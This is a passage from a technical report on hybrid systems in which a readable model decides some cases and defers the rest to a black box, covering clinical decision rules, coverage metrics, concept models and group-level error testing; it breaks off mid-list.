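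Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, applied the rules to 200 patients. The rules caught all 37 fractures and had a specificity of 40.5%. They would spare about 66 of the 163 patients without fractures an X-ray, a coverage of about 33% of all 200 patients.

The Canadian C-Spine Rule does the same for neck injuries. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* reports that the rule's developers recorded 20 findings for each of 8,924 alert and stable trauma patients in ten Canadian hospitals. They kept only findings that predicted injury and that two doctors usually agreed on, then combined them with recursive partitioning, a method for growing decision trees. The rule caught all 151 important injuries and would have sent 58.2% of patients for an X-ray, so it covers the other 41.8%. The developers measured this on the same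 patients they had used to build the rule, which tends to overstate performance.

The check on agreement between doctors is worth copying, because a hybrid trained on a database takes recorded findings such as "bone is tender" as correct. If two nurses examine the same ankle and record different answers, the hybrid can decide the case with one answer and defer it with the other.

A sensitivity of 100% is less reassuring when it comes from few injuries. The ankle rules caught all 37 fractures in Yazdani and colleagues' study, which shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rules miss fewer than about 8% of fractures. The Canadian CT Head Rule, which selects patients with head injuries for a CT scan, caught every patient who needed brain surgery in the study that developed it, but there were only 44. *Validation of the sensitivity of the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study (NEXUS)*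 head CT instrument, which also tested the Canadian rule, puts the lower confidence limit for that sensitivity at 92%.

In the later study, the Canadian rule's high-risk criteria caught 98.7% of patients who needed surgery and missed three. Two had bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer lining and had seemed well for a long time before getting worse. Doctors can read the rule and see that it fails for such patients because it relies on symptoms they don't yet have. Finding the same weakness in a black box would require collecting many more missed cases and looking for a pattern.

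### From the rule's coverage to real savings

The rule in the C-spine study covers 41.8% of patients but would have cut X-rays by only 18.3 percentage points, from 76.5% of patients to 58.2%, because doctors were already sparing 23.5% of patients an X-ray on their own judgement. Likewise, if an office's staff already settle 30% of applications in a few seconds, a scorecard that takes over those applications adds coverage but saves hardly any work.

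The saving also depends on whether people follow the rule. Results from hospitals vary widely:

| Rule and intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle rules, training for the whole orthopaedic team | 31.8% fewer X-ray requests |
| Ottawa ankle rules, electronic notification when ordering | 45.1% of requests met the rules before, 45.7% after |
| Canadian CT Head Rule, teaching and a mandatory reminder | scans rose from 62.8% to 76.2% of patients, and from 67.5% to 74.1% in the control group |
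| Canadian CT Head Rule, reminders with audit and feedback | scans went from 41.5% to 39.8%, and from 42.9% to 42.7% in the control group |

The first result comes from a small study without a control group, *Implementation of Ottawa Ankle Rules in University Hospital Emergency Room*. It agrees with a 2003 review, cited in the study, which estimated that the rules could avoid 30% to 40% of unnecessary X-rays. That is close to the coverage in Yazdani and colleagues' data, so full compliance seems possible for a newly trained team that knows it is being observed.

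The second comes from *Are Electronic Notifications in Imaging Order Communication Systems an Effective Means of Changing Clinicians' Behaviour?*, which counted 366 ankle X-rays before the notification and 473 after it. Before the notification, 201 requests did not meet the rules, and about 157 of those X-rays showed no fracture. The other 44 or so apparently did show one. The rules catch nearly every fracture in trials, so the doctors had probably left some findings off the request forms. A deferral rule that used those forms would have denied X-rays to patients with broken ankles.

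The two head-injury trials were randomised. In the first, doctors had to check off the rule before the imaging department would perform a scan, and scanning still rose in both groups. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging decision rules* reports that the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.16). *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients with mild traumatic brain injuries* suggests a ceiling effect because the hospitals were already close to the estimated safe scanning rate of 62.4%. That would explain why scanning did not fall below its starting level, but not why it rose to nearly 14 percentage points above the safe rate while the reminder was in place.

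A similar package of teaching and reminders did reduce neck imaging in a parallel study of the C-Spine Rule. The approach worked with one rule but not the other, which suggests that an organisation cannot predict compliance from a rule's accuracy.

An automated hybrid avoids part of this problem because the software applies the deferral rule to every case. The problem returns when staff can override the transparent model or request a second opinion. The useful figure is then the share of cases the transparent model actually settled, which an organisation can count from its records.

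### Easy cases raise coverage

Coverage counts every case equally, so a dataset full of obvious cases has high coverage. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, estimate that Canadian emergency departments see 185,000 alert, stable patients at risk of neck injury each year, of whom 0.9% have a fracture. A rule that cleared all of these patients would have 100% coverage and a selective risk of 0.9%, but it would miss about 1,700 fractures a year.

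The defer trees of Heile and colleagues show how different the covered and deferred cases can be. These are the errors for single defer trees on test data:

| Dataset | Error on cases the tree decides | Error on cases it defers |
|---|---|---|
| Pol | 0.07% | 6.6% |
| Phishing | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Bike | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Heloc | 25.6% | 36.4% |

On Pol, the tree handles cases that almost any reasonable model would get right. Its readable reasons are accurate, but they go to the people least likely to dispute the result. On Heloc, which concerns home loans, about one in four decisions is wrong even among the cases the tree handles. Readable reasons are more useful there because applicants have many wrong decisions to challenge.

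Coverage can also be high for one outcome and low for the other. The two census rules of Wang and Lin, for example, decide most cases but never predict a high income. Suppose a lender approves 800 applicants and refuses 200, and its rules decide 700 of the approvals and 20 of the refusals. Coverage is 72%, but only 10% of the refused applicants get a readable reason, and they are the ones who will ask for it. Reporting coverage separately for each decision shows this gap and takes no extra data.

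### Long explanations count as much as short ones

A case decided by one two-part rule adds as much to the coverage figure as a case that takes 20 questions across three trees. Heile and colleagues partly address this by reporting path lengths. With deferral limited to 50%, the sequences needed at most 7.5 questions per case on average to come within two points of XGBoost, and 5.5 were enough on most datasets.

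"Transparent" can be defined very broadly. Wang and Lin plot a linear model with 303 non-zero weights at 100% coverage in their charts, though they call it practically a black box. If any model that a patient reader could trace by hand counted as transparent, most ensembles would qualify too.

One remedy is to report coverage at several lengths. Suppose a sequence of three trees covers 88% of cases. The first tree decides 60% with at most four questions, the second another 20% with at most nine, and the third the last 8% with up to 15. The system's coverage is then 60%, 80% or 88%, depending on how many questions its readers will accept. Two hybrids with the same total coverage can differ greatly at the shorter lengths.

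### A two-point tolerance can hide many errors

Researchers often call a hybrid as good as its black box if their accuracies are within two percentage points. A hybrid that is two points less accurate makes about 6% more errors than a black box that is wrong on 32% of cases, but twice as many as one that is wrong on 2%.

In the results of Heile and colleagues, a single tree passes the two-point test on each of these datasets without deferring anything:

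| Dataset | XGBoost's errors per 10,000 cases | Single tree's errors per 10,000 cases | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3,243 | 3,275 | 1% |
| Droid (malicious apps) | 282 | 373 | 32% |
| Churn | 426 | 576 | 35% |
| Pol | 155 | 277 | 79% |

On Droid, the tree makes about a third more mistakes than XGBoost, so few security teams would consider their accuracy comparable.

A stricter test allows at most 10% more errors than the black box. The single tree then passes on 13 of the 25 datasets instead of 17. The sequences of defer trees, limited to 25% deferral, pass on 23, failing only on Rl and Tic-tac-toe. The stricter test strengthens the case for a hybrid because it identifies datasets where deferring a small share of cases removes a large share of the tree's extra errors. On Pol, deferring about 15% of cases removes all of the tree's extra errors.

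## Share of cases handled on images and text

On images, the transparent models in hybrid systems have decided 90% to 98% of cases, but their readable reasons rely heavily on neural networks. On text, the transparent model in a hybrid by Wang and Lin decides 65% of cases in a task where the whole system is right on only 60.5% of cases.

Readable rules are harder to write for images and text than for tables because they need features that have a clear meaning. Income and age in a loan table do, but a colour photograph of 448 by 448 pixels is a list of about 600,000 brightness values. The rule "if pixel 90,412 is brighter than 130, the bird is a warbler" is easy to follow, but it explains nothing about the bird and fails if the bird is in a different part of the photograph. Wang and Lin exclude raw images from their method for this reason. Text is easier than images because each word has a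 meaning, although the meaning of a sentence also depends on how the words combine.

### What "transparent" covers when a network supplies the features

For images, researchers usually add a step that turns pixels into named features, called concepts, such as "grey legs" or "solid belly pattern". In a concept bottleneck model, one part, nearly always a neural network, estimates the concepts from the image. Another part, which can be a rule list or a scorecard, predicts the label from the concepts alone.

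The coverage reported in papers on these systems is the share of images for which a simpler model handles the step from concepts to label. If coverage included only decisions that people can follow in full, it would be zero, because nobody can follow the network's part.

That step can still be useful to read, because people can check some of the concepts. A birdwatcher told that a bird is a warbler because of its grey legs can look at the legs, but a patient told that a mole is malignant because of an "atypical pigment network" has to trust the detector. Errors in detecting the concepts also accumulate. If a rule uses three concepts and the detector gets each one right on 90% of images, it gets all three right on only about 73%, assuming independent errors.

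### Route, interpret, repeat

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, start with a trained image classifier and hand its work over to simpler models, which they call experts, in several rounds:

1. They train detectors that estimate concepts from the classifier's internal representation of the image. They keep a concept only if its detector scores above 70% on validation data, measured by accuracy or AUC.
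2. A selector, which is a small neural network, takes the concept values and outputs a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5 or above, the image goes to this round's expert.
3. The expert predicts the label from the concepts. It learns from the original classifier's outputs and the true labels.
4. For the images left over, they retrain the last layers of the classifier on the difference between its output and the expert's. This gives a new black box that specialises in those images.
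5. They repeat from step 2 with the new black box, until the experts cover at least 90% of images or the black box's accuracy on the remainder falls below 70%.

Each expert learns mainly from the images that reach it. Suppose the first three selectors give an image scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, so the first two pass it on and the third keeps it. The image's weight in training the third expert is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34.

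Each round has its own coverage target. For detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the targets were 60%, 20% and 15%, and the three experts together handled 98% of the test images. For recognising 200 species of bird, all six rounds had a target of 20%, and the experts together handled 90% or 95%, depending on the original classifier. The six targets can total 120% because each one applies to the selector's choices over all training images, including those that earlier experts have already taken.

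Accuracy fell slightly over the rounds. With a vision transformer as the original classifier, the bird system classified about 92% of images correctly after the first round, the same as the transformer alone, and the black box still gave most of the correct answers. After six rounds, the experts decided 95% of images and the system classified 90% correctly.

### Accuracy at 90% coverage

The first four rows of the table give the final results as the percentage of correct answers, and the last three give them as AUC on a scale of 0 to 100. The third column gives the best result from a single concept-based model that decides every image.

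| Task and original classifier | Original classifier | Best single concept model | Experts' coverage | Experts, on the images they decide | Whole hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 88 | 81 | 90% | 86 | 84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 92 | 89 | 95% | 91 | 90 |
| Animals, ResNet | 89 | 88 | 91% | 87 | 86 |
| Animals, vision transformer | 99 | 96 | 94% | 97 | 94 |
| Skin lesions | 96 | 94 | 90% | 95 | 92 |
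| Skin lesions, second dataset | 85 | 73 | 94% | 84 | 82 |
| Fluid on chest X-rays | 91 | 81 | 98% | 87 | 86 |

The whole hybrid built by Ghosh and colleagues is two to five points worse than the original classifier on every task. With the ResNet, it makes 16 errors per 100 birds instead of 12, and with the vision transformer, it makes 6 errors per 100 animals instead of 1. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts do not compromise the classifier's performance, and the experts' scores are close to the original ones. But the experts' scores leave out the images they deferred, which are the hardest, while the original classifier's scores include them.

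The accuracy on the deferred images follows from the other columns. In the first row, 0.84 = 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × the black box's accuracy on the deferred images, so that accuracy is about 66%, give or take ten points for rounding. Ghosh and colleagues found that the original classifier also did badly on these images. If it was also right on 66% of them, it must have been right on about 90% of the images the experts handled, compared with 86% for the experts.

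Some of these hybrids may be unnecessary, judging by the third column. On both animal tasks and the first skin task, a single concept model that decides every image did better than the hybrid. The hybrid was clearly better than the best single model on the second skin dataset, the X-rays and the birds with a ResNet. The second skin dataset tests a classifier trained on the first, so the hybrid's nine-point advantage there was on images of a kind it had not seen in training.

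### How readable the experts are

The experts are themselves small neural networks, most with ten hidden neurons. The logical rule that accompanies a prediction comes from a search done afterwards. The search keeps only the concepts the expert weights most heavily for the predicted label, sets the others to zero and checks whether the prediction stays the same. If it changes, the search adds a few more concepts and tries again.

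The resulting rule names concepts that were enough to produce the label for that one image with all other concepts switched off. Another bird could satisfy the same rule, have additional concepts, and get a different label, so the rule is not a sufficient explanation of the kind that a rule list gives.

Some of the rules are also very long. The ResNet took about 80 concepts on average to correctly identify a rhinoceros auklet, while the vision transformer took six in the same expert round. For a weasel, the ResNet took 80 and the vision transformer took three, though in a different round from the ResNet. Few people could use an 80-concept rule, so the ResNet's 90% coverage includes many images whose explanations are too long to be useful.

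The concepts helped expose a fault in one test. Ghosh and colleagues built a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of forest. The classifier learned to rely on the background and was right on 96% of waterbirds on water but 67% of those on land. The rule for one misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". After they removed the background information from the classifier and retrained the experts, accuracy was between 89% and 91% in both settings. They had planted this fault and included background concepts for the experts to use. A fault that involves no named concept would not appear in any rule.

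### Concept models that ask a person

An image system can also ask a person about one concept instead of handing over the whole case. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains a system that can defer individual concepts, the final label, or both. Each concept and the label has its own version of the learning-to-defer loss described earlier, and the training objective is the sum of these losses.

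In one example, the system has to identify a sparrow's species from 112 concepts and defers five of them to a person. Grass covers part of the bird's underside, the bill is not clearly cone-shaped and the back is barely visible. The system names the right species with the person's answers and the wrong one without them. The list of deferred concepts also shows the person why the system asked for help.

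The concept part and the label part are trained separately because, if they learn together, the concept scores can carry extra information that helps predict the label but has nothing to do with the named concept. A score for "grey legs" might then also encode the colour of the sky. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it makes the concept scores misleading.

Coverage depends on the penalty for deferring, which ranges from 0 to 1, and on how good the person is:

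| Data | Who answers deferred questions | Penalty | Coverage of the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | simulated person, always right | 0.05 | 30% |
| Artificial data | simulated person, always right | 0.15 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | real people's labels; simulated, always right on concepts | 0 | 82% |
| Birds | simulated, always right on species but not on concepts | 0.10 | 75% |
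| Birds | simulated, always right on species but not on concepts | 0.50 | 89% |

On the bird data, coverage was close to zero for penalties of 0.05 or less, because the simulated helper always knows the species and asking it is the best policy when the penalty is low. Coverage therefore depends on the helper as much as on the model. A real helper who misidentified birds would raise coverage without improving the model.

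Label coverage also excludes the questions people answer about concepts. Suppose the system handles 100 photographs with 16 concepts each and decides 95% of the 1,600 concept values itself. A person has to answer the other 80 questions. These could all concern five photographs, or they could be spread across 80 photographs, so that a person has to look at 80 of the 100 even if the system predicts every label. The useful figure for staffing is the share of images that need no human answer.

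Deferring concepts and deferring labels both improved accuracy on CIFAR-10H, where the concepts cannot always separate a deer from a cat. With no penalty for deferring, the full system was right on 98.4% of images, compared with 91.9% when it could defer only the label and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. An ordinary network that could defer the label reached 94.7%. At a penalty of 0.5, where people gave little help, the concept system fell to 82.9% and the ordinary network to 87.8%, so forcing every decision through the 16 concepts lowered accuracy by about five points.

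On the bird images, deferring concepts to the simulated person gave no clear benefit because that person made mistakes about them. Pugnana and colleagues describe their system as interpretable by design, but it uses three-layer neural networks both to estimate the concepts and to turn them into a label. A reader can see which concepts went into a decision but not how the system combined them. Replacing the network that produces the label with a scorecard would make that step transparent but would probably reduce accuracy.

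### Word rules in front of a black box

Wang and Lin tested their hybrids on two text problems. They reduced each text to the words it contains and ignored word order, so they didn't need a neural network to extract the features.

The first problem was to predict whether a Yelp review of a doctor had received at least one "useful" vote. Almost exactly half of the 25,901 reviews had. In a hybrid system with XGBoost as the fallback, a rule set decided 64.9% of the test reviews, and the system as a whole was right on 60.5%. With a linear model in place of the rules, the figures were 51.7% and 61.3%. Both systems did better than guessing, which would be right on about half, but they were wrong on about two in five reviews, so even 65% coverage means little.

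The rules are easy to follow, but the words in them have no obvious connection with usefulness. One rule calls a review useful if it contains "age" but not "worth". Another requires "let" without "lab" or the word stem "occas". The only rule for calling a review not useful requires that "seem", "night", "cant" and "saw" all be absent. Long reviews are more likely to contain any given word, so this last rule may mostly pick out short ones. If so, the rule "fewer than 50 words" might work as well and would be much more informative to a reviewer.

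The label is also doubtful because Yelp readers could not vote "not useful", so a good review that few people saw counts as useless. This noise limits any model's accuracy.

The second problem was to predict from critics' reviews whether a film's gross profit would exceed 30% of its budget. The hybrid rule sets did slightly better than the black box at low coverage, which Wang and Lin attribute to the black box overfitting its 2,069 word features. The test set had only 124 films, so each film counts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and a small lead could easily be chance. Always predicting failure would be right on about 63% of the 616 films they used.

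### First stages written by a language model

Bag-of-words rules perform poorly partly because the search uses only data on which words occur with which outcome. A large language model can also use the words' meanings. An organisation could give the model some labelled messages, have it write rules or a short program, and run the program on new messages, calling the model again only for those the program defers. Recent studies have tested parts of this arrangement.

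*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory* (2026) checks whether the files in which developers describe their software to AI coding agents match the code. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out sentences that state a rule about which parts of the code may depend on which, and rewrote each one in a structured form. An ordinary program then checked the rules against the code, and a person reviewed every structured rule. A text pattern was a poor substitute for the language model in the first step, because only 28% of the sentences it selected were rules, and it missed 20% of the sentences behind the 184 rules that the study checked.

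As in the image systems, an opaque step extracts the features and a readable step decides. The opaque step is safer here because a person can review 184 rules once, whereas nobody could review the extracted features of 10,000 new messages a day.

Language models may also write worse rules than a dedicated search would find. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), GPT-4 had to work out a hidden rule from labelled examples. It found a rule equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, against 82.4% for a statistical model that searches over logical formulas. Its rules tended to combine many more features, and it did badly on rules of the form "one or the other but not both". GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do much better, but the result is a reason to test written rules on labelled cases before using them. Neither study has a coverage figure, because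 neither system defers cases to a fallback.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) concerns software package names that coding models invent. Attackers can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code. About half of the invented names were already registered on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, so a one-line rule that rejects unregistered names would miss those. More detailed rules detected invented names about as well as a random forest. Improving the code that extracts and cleans the names helped much more than changing the classifier.

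The same study tried a second language model as a fallback when the first one failed. A fallback from the same model family succeeded in only about one in six of these cases, presumably because related models make similar mistakes. If one model both writes a hybrid's rules and decides its deferred cases, a misunderstanding could likewise affect both parts.

Checking the rules against the language model's answers costs less than checking them against human labels, but it measures how often the rules and the model disagree, not how often the rules are wrong. If there are two possible outcomes, the rules disagree with the model on 3% of the covered messages, and the model is wrong on 8% of them, the rules could be wrong on anything from 5% to 11%.

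### Readable first stages and small ones

A first stage that takes little compute is not necessarily transparent. A small neural network can handle most messages without passing them to a larger model, yet be no easier to interpret than the larger one.

| First stage | What a person can read | Calls to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules or a short program | the whole decision | deferred messages only |
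| Linear model on word counts | the weights, if there are few | deferred messages only |
| Rules on features from a small network | the rules but not the features | deferred messages only |
| Small neural network or small language model | nothing | deferred messages only |
| Rules on features from the large model | the rules but not the features | every message |

The method in the last row saves no calls to the large model. A rule such as "send to a nurse if the patient mentions a side effect" is short, but applying it requires deciding whether each message mentions a side effect. If the large model does that, the organisation pays for as many calls as before.

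Even keyword rules save money only at sufficient volume. If a call to the black-box model costs one cent, and writing and reviewing the rules takes 20 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, the rules must handle 100,000 messages to recover their cost. At 40% coverage, a bank with a million messages a month would reach that number in about a week, while a clinic with 5,000 a month would need more than four years. The clinic might still want the rules because the reasons for their decisions are readable.

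A system with several stages needs two figures, the share of cases the transparent model decides and the share that reaches the last model. If keyword rules settle 30% of messages and a small neural network settles another 45%, the rules' coverage is 30%, and only 25% of messages reach the large model.

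## Testing the deferral rule before release

A hybrid system can have high coverage and good average accuracy even if its deferral rule sends the wrong cases to the fallback. Several tests can reveal a bad rule before an organisation starts using it. Tests that measure errors need labelled cases that were not used to train the models or choose their settings. Comparing groups also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, even if the models never use that information.

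### Errors on covered and deferred cases

The simplest test is to measure error rates separately for covered and deferred cases. With the single defer trees of Heile and colleagues, the error rate was higher on deferred cases in all nine datasets reported, but it was more than ten times as high only on Phishing and Pol.

A high ratio is acceptable, since a deferral rule should defer the hard cases. It is more useful to compare the fallback with the transparent model on the same deferred cases. The transparent model can answer them too, by predicting the most common outcome in each "defer" leaf or among the cases that no rule fits. If the fallback doesn't improve on those predictions enough to justify deferring the cases, the system should not defer them.

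A hybrid can fail this comparison even when training seemed to go well. In this invented example, a tree has two leaves with 1,000 training cases each, and the organisation can defer the cases from only one leaf.

| Leaf | Tree's error | Black box's error in training | Black box's error on new cases | Apparent gain from deferring, points | Real gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are mostly noise | 20% | 3% | 22% | 17 | −2 |
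| Pattern is too complex for a small tree | 15% | 1% | 4% | 14 | 11 |

Training would defer the noisy leaf, where deferral does harm, and keep the one where it would help. The black box can memorise individual outcomes, but the tree cannot, because it gives all 1,000 cases in a leaf the same answer. Memorising avoids more training errors in noisier leaves, so an overfitted black box leads the rule to defer cases that no model can predict. On new cases, memorising increases errors. If a random 20% of outcomes are reversed, a model that copies the outcome of the most similar training case is wrong whenever exactly one of the two outcomes is reversed, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

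Out-of-sample predictions, made by copies of the black box trained without the case being predicted, reveal the problem. In the example, they would put the black box's error in the noisy leaf near 22% instead of 3%. If the black box's out-of-sample error in a leaf is no lower than the tree's error, the leaf fails the check and should hold a prediction instead of "defer". The check uses every training case, so it gives more cases per leaf than a held-out sample a quarter the size of the training set.

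Heile and colleagues found no benefit from training the trees on such predictions, but they compared only the accuracy of the finished systems, so their experiment does not show how well the predictions identify bad leaves.

The fallback's error on deferred cases can be much higher than its average error. The table shows this for sequences of defer trees that deferred at most 25% of cases. The last column is for XGBoost after retraining with more weight on the deferred region.

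| Dataset | XGBoost's error on all cases | XGBoost's error on deferred cases | Retrained XGBoost's error on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 9.4% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| Adult Income | 13.0% | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| Bike | 5.0% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| Phishing | 2.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| COMPAS | 32.4% | 36.7% | 36.5% |

On the Shopping dataset, the system deferred 20% of cases, which accounted for nearly two thirds of its errors. Retraining the fallback model, XGBoost, made no measurable difference on any of the five datasets, so it neither caused overfitting nor improved accuracy on the deferred cases. An organisation that retrains its fallback should compare the two versions on deferred cases and keep the original if the new one is worse.

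### Retraining with other seeds

A random seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as which rule the search tries to change next. If a hybrid's coverage depends heavily on the seed, the released system's coverage is partly due to chance.

Ferry and colleagues reran the search for hybrid rule sets with different seeds at 20 values of the deferral penalty β. Coverage varied so much between runs with the same β that raising β did not reliably raise it. Small changes in β can matter too, as the jump in coverage on Adult Income showed. A system whose β lies just below such a jump could change completely after a small adjustment, so an organisation has to vary the settings as well as the seed.

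They also trained Companion Rule Lists with ten seeds. Each list offers several levels of coverage, but the gaps between levels can be wide. On COMPAS, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage had to accept about 75% in half the runs. On Adult Income, a user who wanted at least 25% had to accept 50% in half the runs. Such a user might lose accuracy by accepting more coverage than they needed.

HybridCORELS avoids this problem by requiring a minimum coverage, and its coverage varied little across five random train/test splits. Changing the split is a better test than changing the seed for a method like this, because its search is exhaustive rather than random.

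Sequences of defer trees varied more. With deferral limited to 25%, Heile and colleagues found these deferral rates over five divisions of the data:

| Dataset | Average deferral rate | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| California | 21.1% | 2.2 |
| Adult Income | 22.2% | 3.1 |
| Rl | 14.4% | 6.2 |
| COMPAS | 12.3% | 11.4 |
| Churn | 5.3% | 5.4 |

Part of the variation comes from choosing the settings afresh for each division of the data. An organisation that retrains and retunes its system every year would do the same. On COMPAS, the staff who handle deferred cases could receive almost no cases one year and a quarter of all cases the next.

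Two runs with the same coverage can also cover different people. If each run covers 70% of people, the two covered groups overlap by 40% to 70% of all people. Between 0% and 60% of people would then get the readable rule in one run and the black box in the other, and if the groups were independent, 42% would. Comparing accuracy won't detect this, because hybrids with identical predictions can have different covered regions.

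To measure how much the deferral rule depends on the random seed, an organisation can train ten versions with different seeds and count how many cover each person in the held-out data, meaning that the transparent model decides the case. The route is stable for people covered by all ten versions or by none. For someone covered by five, getting a readable reason depends on the seed. A large group of such people is a warning, even if all ten versions are equally accurate. One remedy is to keep the rules that recur across versions. Picking the version with the best test score doesn't solve the problem, because the best of ten scores is partly chance, and the chosen version would need a fresh test.

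### Confident mistakes in the covered region

The fallback cannot correct cases that the transparent model decides, so tests of the deferred cases miss the transparent model's high-confidence mistakes.

A tree can make such mistakes because it gives everyone in a leaf the same confidence. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 past applicants in a leaf repaid their loans, so the tree predicts repayment with 95% confidence. Of the 100 who do seasonal work, 40 defaulted, compared with 10 of the other 900. With any threshold up to 95%, the tree decides every case in the leaf, although its prediction is wrong for 40% of seasonal workers and about 1% of everyone else. The leaf is still perfectly calibrated and could meet a certified limit on selective risk, because calibration and selective risk are both averages over everyone in it.

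Both the transparent model and the black box can learn the same misleading pattern. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who most need the model because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

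There are three ways to look for confident mistakes:

- Sort the covered cases into confidence bands and calculate the error rate in each. The rate should fall as confidence rises. If the least confident band has a lower error rate than the covered cases as a whole, raising the threshold to remove it will increase the selective risk. For example, removing 200 cases with 3 errors from 6,500 cases with 260 errors raises the selective risk from 4.00% to 4.08%.
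- Train a small tree on the covered held-out cases to predict where the transparent model is wrong. In the loan example, the tree would probably ask about seasonal work. The search can also find patterns that are only chance, so the organisation has to confirm them on other cases.
- Run the fallback on the covered cases and list those where its answer differs. With two possible outcomes, exactly one of the two must be wrong. If they disagree on 300 of 6,500 covered cases, people can check those 300 instead of all 6,500. This works on new cases before anyone knows their outcomes, but it misses mistakes that the two models share, as they might with the chest tubes.

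When one of these checks finds a group like the seasonal workers, the fix is to add a question to the tree or a rule that defers them. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because they are in one of the most confident leaves.

### Errors and coverage by group

Deferring uncertain cases usually lowers the average error on the remaining cases, but Jones and colleagues found that it can also widen the gap in error between groups. They tested neural networks on five datasets: photographs of celebrities, photographs of birds, chest X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. In each dataset, they formed groups by combining the correct answer with a feature that misleads the model. In the X-ray data, for example, one group was patients with fluid but no tube or other device. The networks did not receive the group labels.

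Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The results for the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, were less good:

- On the celebrity photographs, its accuracy fell. The more confident the network was about a photograph from this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On the birds, X-rays and comments, its accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
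- On the sentence pairs, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half the cases. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative when its answer is wrong. They measure confidence as ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives its own answer, so a p of 50% gives a confidence of 0 and a p of 88% gives a confidence of 1. With a threshold τ, the model abstains when the margin is between −τ and τ. It answers correctly when the margin is τ or higher, and incorrectly when it is −τ or lower.

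A higher threshold removes both right and wrong answers, and accuracy on the remaining cases rises if it removes a larger share of the wrong ones. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold always increases accuracy when the model starts out right on more than half of the group, which puts the curve's centre above zero, and always lowers it when the model starts out right on fewer than half. Jones and colleagues prove this for all symmetric distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave below the mean. Bell curves belong to this class.

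An invented example shows how the average can hide this. Group A has 9,000 people and group B has 1,000. Their margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for group A and −0.25 for group B. The threshold is 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error if the model decides every case | 6.7% | 59.9% | 12.0% |
| Coverage with the threshold | 69.8% | 33.2% | 66.1% |
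| Errors among covered cases | 56 of 6,279 (0.9%) | 227 of 332 (68.2%) | 283 of 6,611 (4.3%) |

The overall error on covered cases falls from 12.0% to 4.3%. But people in group B are less than half as likely to get a readable decision, and more than two thirds of the readable decisions they get are wrong. They account for 5% of the covered cases and 80% of the errors.

Jones and colleagues compare their models with a reference that makes the same number of right and wrong decisions at each threshold, but keeps the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers in every group. In the example, the threshold keeps 72% of all right answers and 24% of all wrong ones. Applying these shares to group B leaves about 289 right answers and 141 wrong ones, an accuracy of 67%, compared with the threshold's actual accuracy of 32% in that group. Jones and colleagues' models also did much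 worse than this reference on the worst group.

Jones and colleagues also derive a condition that a model must meet to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold, assuming that it is right on more than half of each group. When the threshold rises from zero, the model first defers cases with margins near zero. These borderline cases must be more common in the worst group than in the other groups, by a factor at least equal to the ratio of the error rates. If a model is wrong on 20% of the worst group and 5% of everyone else, borderline cases must be at least four times as common in the worst group. In their simulations, models rarely met this condition.

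One remedy that worked was making the groups' accuracy more equal before any abstention. Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, retraining the networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. The worst group's accuracy then rose steadily as the models abstained more, at about the same rate as the reference, though small gaps remained on the birds and X-rays. The method requires a group label for each training case, which organisations often don't have.

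None of these experiments used a transparent model, but the argument about margins applies to any model with a confidence score. It is harder to predict how often a small tree or scorecard will have a group with many confident mistakes, so each organisation has to measure it.

The effect on each group also depends on the fallback. Suppose the fallback is wrong on 10% of the deferred people in group A and 30% of those in group B. The system's error is then 3.6% for group A and 42.7% for group B. Both rates are lower than when the model decided every case, and the gap between them has narrowed from 53 points to 39, even though it has widened among covered cases. Group B's error would fall further if the system deferred everyone in the group, since the fallback is wrong about them less than half as often as the transparent model. Deferring people because they belong to a group may be unlawful,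 so the organisation would have to find other features that identify the cases the transparent model gets wrong.

The test should report four figures for each group: coverage, selective risk, the fallback's error on deferred cases and system error. These estimates are less certain for small groups. If the transparent model makes 5 errors on 100 covered people from a group, its true error rate on covered people from that group could be as high as 10%, by the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence. The organisation may have to collect more cases from that group before release.

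### Reading the rules

People can also find faults in a transparent model by reading it, without labelled data. This is one of the rule lists that Ferry and colleagues trained with HybridCORELS on ACS Employment, the census records from Texas. The reference person is the household member listed first on the survey form.

1. Older and disabled: no job.
2. Husband of the reference person: has a job.
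3. Older and native-born: no job.
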